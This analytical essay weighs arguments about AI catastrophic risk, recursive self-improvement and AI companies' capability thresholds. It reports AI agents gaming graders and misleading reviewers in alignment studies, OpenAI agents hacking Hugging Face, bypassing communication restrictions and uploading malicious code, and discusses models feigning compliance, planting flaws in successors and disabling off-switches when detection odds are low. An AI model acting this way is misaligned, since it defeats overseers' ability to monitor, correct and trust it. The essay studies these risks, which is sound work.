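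Developers can also limit what a model has access to, watch its actions and shut it down. Premise 3 requires all of these controls to fail past some level of capability, and nobody has shown that such a level exists or where it would be. The decline in monitorability makes the premise more plausible because it weakens a control that companies rely on now. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress in general to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring, according to Kahn. If companies slow down when they can no longer see what their models are doing, premise 2 might be false for that reason alone.

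### Whether safety research can keep up

The main reply to premise 2 is that AI speeds up safety research as well. Anthropic gives this as its reason for automating alignment research, which it wants to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. If AI development and safety research both became ten times as fast, people would have less time between models, but each new model would have had as much safety work done on it as before.

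Capability research and safety research may not speed up equally, though. Suppose AI speeds up every task it can do tenfold, but people still have to do 5% of capability research and 20% of safety research. Capability research would then go 6.9 times as fast and safety research 3.6 times as fast. Safety research would be much faster than today but still fall behind. These percentages are invented, and the real result would depend on what share of safety research AI can do.

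In an April 2026 experiment by Anthropic, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%. The result is encouraging for the prospect of people keeping control, because the experiment had a weak model supervise a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings over five days. The human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The models under study were tiny, with about half a billion weights in the supervisor and four billion in the student. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems that they hadn't used to develop it. Another leading method worked on the mathematics problems but not the coding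 ones.

When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't get good enough judgements from the base model, so a better attempt might succeed. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents were working with.

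The agents also cheated in ways the team had not foreseen. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer, resubmitting everything and seeing whether the score rose. When the team closed such loopholes, the agents found others. The task had an answer key, and the team could test the methods on fresh data. Without these, it would be much harder to tell cheating from progress.

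In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a broader test. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten measurable failures, including deception, flattering the user's opinions and giving in to harmful requests. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the failure, without significantly harming the general abilities the team measured. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

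Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

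In another part of the study, closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced a version that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the model Anthropic released closed 72%. So a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger successor, at least on failures that people have already identified and can measure.

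A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most cases were harmless attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same method, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The monitor and the agents were the same model, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The true rate could therefore be higher, and agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might be caught less often.

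*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the study, warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The team also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. When a failure is too new or too rare to have a test, agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may keep improving but more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get, a conclusion close to premise 2.

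Someone also has to decide which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, then asked models which proposal in each pair was better.

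The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match them 77% of the time, and random choices would match 50%. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that their results could be due to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Claude Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

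TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed, so a model with better judgement than the experts would also lose points. But that would be an odd explanation for scores near chance, since experts mostly agreed on the pairs. For now, agents can search for fixes much faster than people can, but people still have to choose the problems and decide whether the solutions matter. Safety research depends on such decisions more than capability research does, so premise 2 is likely to hold if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

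### Whether AI would refuse to build its successor

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks recursive self-improvement might stop by itself. The usual argument is that an AI system with almost any goal would improve itself, because greater ability helps with every goal. Salib replies in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a stronger system would threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that it would threaten people. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" loosely, for systems that act as if they had such states.

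Salib imagines an AI whose goal is to make paper clips. It builds a more capable AI to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware that the old one runs on. Giving the new AI the same goal may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal and the more capable one wins. The first AI could rewrite its own code instead of building another system, but the result might still develop new aims in the process and protect them. To improve itself safely, the AI would have to solve the alignment problem that people haven't solved.

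The outcome then depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger and to align the improved system. An AI that could improve itself but not see the danger would go ahead. One that could do all three would also go ahead, safely from its own point of view. One that saw the danger but couldn't yet align a successor would hold back. Salib thinks this last case is the most likely, because ordinary human intelligence is enough to understand the danger but has not been enough to solve alignment. He predicts that if AI systems made the decision, progress would level off for a time near human level. He also thinks they might avoid an arms race among themselves, since some work in game theory suggests that programs can cooperate more easily than people.

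The argument is incomplete even for the goal-seeking systems it describes. Such a system might become much more capable through improvements that carry little risk of changing its aims, such as faster chips or better tools. If it expected people to replace it soon, it might also accept a risky upgrade because not upgrading seemed riskier. And if it learned to align successors with itself, it could upgrade without risking its aims, but this wouldn't make people any safer.

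A larger problem is that AI companies tell their models to work on the next one, without waiting for a model to decide to improve itself. Claude Sonnet 5 helped to train a more capable model because researchers gave it that task. A system that simply follows instructions has no stake in its own survival, and the company will retire it within months anyway, so Salib's argument gives it no reason to stop.

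If a model did refuse, its developer would probably treat the refusal as a fault and train it away. The model might instead appear to comply while doing the work badly, or try to give its successor its own aims so that the successor would not threaten it. The motive Salib describes would then make development more dangerous, because it would give a model a reason to plant the kind of hidden flaw that each model passes to the next. His argument is most useful for systems that have already escaped human control. It gives some reason to doubt that a model that had copied itself out of a company would rush to make itself smarter.

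### The case for doing it carefully

If models don't hold back, the people who build them must decide whether to. The computer scientist Jeff Clune co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he has lost sleep over the dangers and has advised governments about them, and he gives three reasons for continuing.

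Clune thinks the benefits of superintelligence outweigh the risks, though he doesn't put a probability on either. He thinks it could cure all diseases, provide an almost free personal education for everyone and supply what people need without wrecking the environment. The comparison changes if people can have most of these benefits a few years later at much lower risk. During the delay, however, people would die of diseases that AI could have cured.

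Clune also believes that humanity will certainly build self-improving AI, so it is best for people who care about safety to be among the builders. This is a good reason for a careful researcher to take a job that a careless one would otherwise get, but a weaker reason to start another company, because a new competitor may make everyone hurry. Even if the technology is inevitable, the pace of development is not fixed, and a faster pace leaves less time for testing.

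His remaining reason is that the same methods can make AI safer. He and his colleagues have built systems that automatically search for prompts that make a model misbehave, or for abilities its developers didn't know it had. Developers can then fix what the search finds. The results from Anthropic support him, with the same limitation, since a search only helps if someone can recognise the failures it finds.

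Clune has a financial interest in the conclusion, though so do many of the people who know most about the subject. Pachocki has a similar interest and makes a similar argument, that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences. But he also thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Doing this research carefully would therefore require being willing to stop. Clune promises to put safety first but does not name anything that would make his company stop.

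## Whether a very capable AI does harm that nobody intended

Clune's promise to put safety first would offer little protection if careful builders were likely to cause a disaster anyway. Premise 4 is that an uncontrolled system past some level of capability would do catastrophic harm whatever its makers intend. Premise 5 is that the harm can happen before the system is released.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three kinds of catastrophe: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last could happen while people stayed alive and even prosperous. They point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain both why an AI would do damage and why intervention and adaptation would fail.

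### Any goal at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. A system could be extremely intelligent in this sense and use all of its skill to make paper clips. The thesis is a reply to people who object that a truly intelligent machine would understand that killing people is wrong.

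Some philosophers think that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without feeling some pull to act on it. If they are right, a machine with complete moral understanding might behave well. But a machine could be very good at planning without that understanding.

The thesis shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Developers try to give their models good goals, so the likelihood of bad ones depends on how well their methods work.

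### Similar means to different goals

An AI with a harmless goal could still be dangerous if the best way to reach that goal is harmful. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot, unless carefully designed, would resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called such tendencies drives, and expected them in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system unless its designers counteracted them.

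Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence" to the idea that systems with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources.

An agent's reason to stop people from switching it off can be outweighed by the risk of being caught. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 81%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90% if nobody noticed. If its operators have a probability d of catching the attempt and stopping the task, the chance of success is 90% × (1 − d), so tampering helps only if d is below 10%.

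An agent that optimises only for its task would leave the switch alone while monitoring was good, and disable it once it was good enough at avoiding detection. Good behaviour in a weak model is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger model with the same goal would behave. But the agent in this example is assumed to have no other aims. If training had also given it a strong aversion to deceiving its operators, it might leave the switch alone even when it could tamper with it undetected. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat the argument as conditional, and don't think every capable AI must seek power.

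AI agents have already used harmful means to pursue an ordinary goal. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This was instrumental convergence on a small scale, since internet access and inside information helped the agents get a good score, but it was far from an attempt to take over the world's resources.

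An agent with a modest goal might never need to go that far, but Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a limited goal can lead an AI to use unlimited resources. An AI whose task is to make exactly a million paper clips can never be certain that it has counted them correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. This argument applies to a system that maximises its probability of success however many resources that takes, but not to one that stops when it is 99% sure, and developers have good reason to prefer the second kind.

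### Whether training can set a goal

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that bad goals are likely, not just possible. They say that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, since nobody chooses the individual weights or knows how to read a goal from them. Training strengthens whatever leads to high-scoring behaviour. Many different goals could lead to the same behaviour during training but to very different behaviour later, in situations that training didn't cover, such as when an AI has enough power to ignore people.

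Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but the people it produced like sweet food and sex rather than wanting as many descendants as possible, and they went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly unpredictable preferences. They think a world with flourishing humans would be the best way to satisfy hardly any of these, because people use resources that the system could use for other things, and might build a rival to it.

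The analogy is good evidence that training won't instil exactly the goal developers have in mind, but weaker evidence that the result would be lethal. Evolution couldn't look ahead, whereas developers can test a model in unfamiliar situations, change its training and try again. The experiments at Anthropic showed that training can greatly reduce deception and other known failures. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that those experiments measured behaviour, which a system with the wrong goals could imitate. But a system could have slightly odd goals and still accept correction. The disagreement is largely about whether roughly the right goals are good enough, and no experiment on today's models can settle that for a superintelligence.

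El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that current models show the opposite of a drive for power, because they flatter users and defer to them too much. This is a fair point against the view that models already want to take over. But flattery also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since developers wanted helpful answers and got models that tell people what they like to hear. El Louadi describes their book as claiming that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity, but they restrict the claim to AI built with methods and understanding like today's, so a reliable way of setting an AI's goals would answer their argument.

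Together, these arguments make premise 4 a serious possibility. They show that nobody currently has a reliable way to rule out catastrophe from an uncontrolled system, but not that catastrophe would follow.

### AI as a normal technology

The most developed case against premise 4 is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

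Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to knowledge and technology. In their account, humans lose control of AI in two steps. AI becomes more capable, and then its capability turns into power. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that the second step will happen and try to give the system good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but want to prevent it from turning into power.

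Engineers already have many ways to prevent a capable system from doing harm that nobody intended. They can give it only the access it needs for a task, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. Simple, reliable programs can supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paper clips as fast as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

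This is a good answer to the fear that AI will take instructions too literally, though it is less convincing about a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to help detect it. But by the reasoning in the off-switch example, a deceptive system would pass the minor tests because they were minor.

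"AI as Normal Technology" also denies that AI could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. It concedes that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but expects few important real-world tasks to be like that. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if that is right, what people can do with AI depends on how good its help is. If the most capable systems shared a fault, people could not safely rely on one of them to restrain another.

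Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the true risk from misalignment is zero. The comparison is useful, but measuring an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit the Earth. If the only decisive test of a superintelligence is to build one, people can't resolve the uncertainty without taking the risk.

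### The pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's effects will take decades, because people and organisations change slowly. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before it clearly raised productivity, since owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In 2025 they thought both the benefits and the risks of AI came mainly from deployment, so the speed of AI research wasn't directly relevant.

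Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now pay more attention to the speed of AI progress. They expect capability to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly to get early warning of its effects. They don't assume that self-improvement will end in superintelligence. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced. They still think the speed of social change will depend more on organisations than on AI capability.

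This argument is more persuasive about benefits than about harms. A hospital has to approve and fund a new treatment and train its staff before AI can help a patient, but an agent can break into a company's computers without anyone's cooperation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their September essay, singling out cyberattacks as an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. Other kinds of catastrophe would probably depend on factories, laboratories or human accomplices, which would slow an AI down as they slow people down.

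### When an agent supplies its own use

The idea that danger depends on use comes from an earlier essay by the two computer scientists, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is an email that urges someone to open an attachment. A marketing department or a criminal could send the same email, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could prevent such misuse at the level of the model only by making it refuse to write emails. Email filters and other defences at the point of attack work better.

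But an agent can choose the target, write the email, build the attachment and send it, putting together the harmful context without a criminal having to supply it. The 2024 essay is mainly about misuse and doesn't examine this case in detail. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

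Kapoor and Narayanan answered in 2026 that an agent's setting still matters, because somebody decides what access it has and who is watching it. They think known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money would do more good if spent on controlling agents than on aligning them. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each.

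This is a strong answer for today's agents, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of premise 3 when they write that control will keep up with more capable agents only if people invest enough in it. They call themselves cautiously optimistic. If a more capable system needs better control to be just as safe, safety depends on both the model and its setting. Limiting capability is then a reasonable way to reduce the risk, though not necessarily the best one.

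Harm that nobody intended can still be somebody's fault. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" or "misaligned" draws attention away from management's decisions. By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident. If carelessness caused the incident, it is good evidence that companies are sometimes careless but weak evidence that careful companies will lose control. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they had not expected this much carelessness.

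### A developer that seizes power

Suppose a company keeps full control of a superintelligent system and its chief executive uses it to take over a country. This would be a catastrophe, but it would be misuse by the developer, so it doesn't support premise 4.

Seizing power has always required help from soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. A leader with millions of obedient AI workers would need far fewer people. The leader could also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve the whole company or government. If that model helped to build its successors, it might make them loyal to the leader too.

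Better alignment doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if "aligned" just means obedient to whoever is in charge. A limit on capability would help by denying the leader such a powerful tool. But a limit that exempted one trusted company or government could leave that organisation without rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, partly for this reason. They note that defending against an uncontrollable superintelligence seems to require central control, whereas defending against people who abuse AI requires spreading power out.

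El Louadi goes further and argues that talk of existential risk distracts from the concentration of power in a few technology companies. The essay's main evidence was that nobody had observed recursive self-improvement or autonomous strategic behaviour by November 2025. The events of 2026 have badly weakened this evidence, but not the concern about concentration. The two dangers also share some remedies. Requiring several people to approve major uses of an internal model, and letting outsiders inspect the records, makes it harder for an executive to abuse the model and for the model to act unnoticed.

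### Great skill without access

A system could be far more skilled than any person but have no money, network connection or control over machines. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, it would have capability without power. If it also had no way to communicate, it would be harmless, but nobody could benefit from it.

A useful version would at least answer questions, and its answers could affect the world through the people who read them. It might persuade someone to connect it to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, if correct, makes this less likely, but the system might not need to persuade anyone to act against their interests. It could give excellent advice for a year, and its owners might then decide on their own that giving it a bank account would be more profitable. It could also hide a flaw in a program that people then installed.

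How dangerous an AI's answers are depends on whether people can check them. A mathematical proof that a simple program can verify is fairly safe to accept from an untrustworthy source. A design for a new drug or a thousand pages of code is much less safe. The case of an isolated AI therefore counts against the claim that capability is dangerous regardless of its setting. However, a company earns more from an AI that can act, so competing companies are unlikely to keep their AIs isolated for long.

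### Harm before release

Premise 5 depends on which harms can begin while a company is still using a model internally.

| Harm | Can it start before release? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks other organisations' computers | Yes, and it has happened | Hacking skill and a route to the internet |
| A model plants a flaw in its successor | Yes | A role in writing training code or data |
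| A leader uses the model to seize power | Yes | Control by very few people |
| Thieves steal the model and misuse it | Yes | Weak security |
| Customers misuse the model | No | Access for outsiders |
| People gradually hand over major decisions to AI | Mostly no | Wide adoption |

Only the attack by an agent and the flaw in a successor are clear cases of harm that nobody intended. There were other incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that OpenAI's agents also used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. They now say that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

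That essay had argued that careless companies tend to fail in the market, using self-driving cars as an example. Cruise took more risks than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. But Cruise operated on public streets, where accidents are easy to see and regulators could revoke its licence. A company's internal use of AI is much harder to observe, so neither customers nor regulators can punish carelessness as easily.

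Premise 5 is therefore right that unintended harm can begin before release, but that doesn't mean the whole catastrophe would happen before anyone could respond. To do worldwide damage, an internal system would still have to escape, acquire resources and overcome people's attempts to stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support their view that AI's dangers will grow continuously. The agents were caught while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce.

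Early failures help only if people learn more from them than how to postpone the next one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber a few feet off the ground who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. Similarly, if an AI disaster is certain eventually, and disasters get worse as AI gets more powerful, then safety measures that merely delay the first disaster make it worse. The argument applies whatever goals an AI has, so it doesn't depend on orthogonality or instrumental convergence.

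The argument's weakest assumption is that a disaster is certain. Cappelen and colleagues defend it by arguing that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. One reply they discuss is mitigation, which would reduce the harm when safety fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's defences against specific dangers are an example. Another reply is to limit AI's capability, which would limit how much harm a failure could do.

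### What a limit would cost

The main reason not to impose such a limit just in case is that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there is no reliable way to quantify these benefits, but a rough calculation is possible. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more capable AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, and a limit delays it by a year. The delay would then result in 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the limit would save that many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. A delay of 20 years would have to lower it by 1.5 points.

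The calculation leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for the limit if counted, and every benefit other than longer lives, which would weaken it. It also assumes the limit works. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. This is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, but a government that does nothing is also relying on an uncertain judgement about the risk.

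They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many people reasonably reject the belief that AI might kill everyone. But people could just as reasonably object to a company exposing them to that risk without their consent, so the principle doesn't clearly favour the developers.

If institutions set the pace, we would lose less from a limit than the calculation suggests. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the objection that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, hold up new treatments. They accept that trials are a bottleneck and want to find ways to make them faster. While the bottleneck lasts, more capable AI would mostly lengthen the queue of drugs waiting for trials. Hospitals could meanwhile take years to make full use of the models they already have. The loss would be greater in computer security, where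 Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions could deprive defenders of powerful AI while determined attackers trained their own.

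## Where a limit on capability could be set

A limit on capability needs a condition that someone can write down, such as a test score or a rate of progress. If the limit applies too early, people lose benefits for little gain in safety, and if it applies too late, the dangerous system already exists. Proposed limits are based on five different measures, and each can trigger the limit too early or too late.

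| What the limit measures | Example | How it could apply too early | How it could apply too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | It can replace a company's researchers | It does well on tests but is unreliable at real work | It is already dangerous in a way the test leaves out |
| How fast progress runs | Capability grows at twice the old pace | Progress speeds up briefly for some other reason | Years' worth of progress arrives before anyone confirms the pace |
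| How closed the research loop is | AI changes AI without human approval | AI tunes a harmless program by itself | People approve changes they don't understand |
| How much compute developers use | A training run passes a fixed size | A huge run produces a harmless model | Better methods produce a dangerous model from a smaller run |
| How much harm to expect | Expected deaths pass a set number | A tiny, speculative chance of extinction outweighs everything else | Developers who doubt the danger estimate almost no harm |

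### What three companies have written down

The most detailed limits on AI research by AI are in AI companies' safety policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. Each sets one threshold for what a model can do and another for how fast progress is.

| Company | What the model can do | How fast progress runs |
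|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at up to five times the cost | "double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | Work as "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | Produce a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" |
| Google | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI |

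All three ability thresholds are high. Suppose AI did 95% of a company's research almost instantly, and people did the other 5% at their usual speed. If compute were no obstacle, research would go nearly 20 times as fast, but the AI couldn't replace the researchers. The speed thresholds are meant to cover cases like this.

Google's speed threshold is the vaguest, because the framework gives no figure for "substantially". It also applies only once AI has accelerated progress, whereas Anthropic's applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. Google's 2025 framework classified accelerated AI research as a misuse risk. The 2026 version puts it in the same section as misalignment, which is closer to the argument that capability itself is dangerous.

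None of these thresholds is a permanent limit. OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development", but only until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google lets development continue but requires stronger security. It also requires a documented case for safety before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. Anthropic commits to a delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

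OpenAI's thresholds may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework because its model Astra had come close to the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level, and described stronger safeguards for its release. Reaching "Critical" therefore does not necessarily prevent a model's release.

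### How Anthropic's limit changed

Anthropic has revised its limit several times. The 2023 policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep running without help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't need stronger safeguards. It made that threshold a trigger for further testing and added a separate threshold for AI research.

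In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. By February 2026, the company was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had reached the lower level (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy later that month, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

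Anthropic's early limits were guesses, and experience suggested that some of them were too low. A critic could still say that Anthropic raises its limits whenever its models approach them. A company that simply wanted to keep going would also find its limits too low, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a limit was raised for that reason or because of experience.

The February rewrite defined acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the growth of AI capabilities overall, which is a much higher bar. In the policy's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would produce two years of such gains in one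 year, or an 81-fold gain.

The July version requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. It also requires that automation plausibly explain much of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

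Two examples show why both baselines matter. Suppose the fastest earlier pace of progress was 1. If many new chips would have raised the pace to 1.8 anyway and AI raises it to 2, progress has doubled, but mostly because of the chips, so Anthropic's limit doesn't apply. Suppose instead that ideas have become so hard to find that progress would have fallen to 0.5 without AI, and AI keeps it at 1. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before, so the limit doesn't apply here either. The company revised its wording in July partly to make this clear.

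Anthropic's reason is that the limit should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and steady progress might stay steady. That makes sense for a limit on speed. But in the second example, AI is responsible for half of the progress, and people may already understand much less of the work. Flaws could pass from one model to the next even if progress doesn't speed up. Anthropic's ability threshold would cover this case only once AI could replace every researcher.

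The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", but it is the most carefully worded of the three. It is also low enough to matter soon, since Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### Six months at five times the pace

OpenAI's limit on AI self-improvement concerns a "generational model improvement", such as the step from its model o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks. The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this limit would apply far too late.

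The framework doesn't define "several months", so the essay uses six. Six months at five times the old pace would bring as much progress as 30 months at the old pace, or about six steps as large as the one from o1 to o3. With the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would rise 243-fold in those six months, compared with threefold at the old pace.

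The calculation understates how much progress OpenAI's threshold would allow, because it assumes that progress jumps immediately to five times the old pace. If the pace instead rose steadily to that level over a year, that year would add another 36 months of progress at the old pace. The company would then have made five and a half years' worth of progress in 18 months before the threshold required it to halt. Under Anthropic's threshold of two times the old pace, a company that took a full year to confirm the acceleration would have made two years' worth.

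OpenAI has a reason to wait several months before halting. Companies release models irregularly, so one unusually quick release might just mean that two projects finished at about the same time, and halting over a false alarm would be very expensive. But a company could slow down after the first month at five times the old pace, while it waits for better evidence, and halt if the acceleration continued.

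OpenAI's threshold for a superhuman research scientist might apply earlier, since the framework calls it the leading indicator. The essay rejects this threshold as too late as well, because a model that meets it can already do AI research better than the best people. The criticism is fair if such a system might be beyond control, as premise 3 suggests. The framework also doesn't define "superhuman", and a model could be better than any person at running experiments but worse than most at choosing them.

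The essay proposes a more definite rule, which is to halt when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. The reasoning is that a good researcher without AI needs about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. It concedes that the figure is "somewhat arbitrary" and perhaps too permissive, but holds that committing to something concrete is more important.

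The limit of two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and METR's latest figures put the best public models at 27 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach the limit in roughly 13 months, near the end of 2027. The essay, written when models were weaker, gave a hopeful estimate of about two years.

When an ability grows exponentially, even a large mistake in setting the limit only modestly changes when it applies. A one-month limit would apply 3.6 months earlier than a two-month limit, and a four-month limit 3.6 months later. If progress accelerated, these differences would be smaller, though people would also have less time to prepare.

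Whether the time horizon measures the right thing matters more. A model could complete two-month software projects half the time and still be poor at choosing research questions, in which case the limit would apply too early. The limit could also apply too late. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled, while public models are still far below a two-month time horizon, so by that estimate a two-month limit is looser than Anthropic's.

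### A limit that rises in steps

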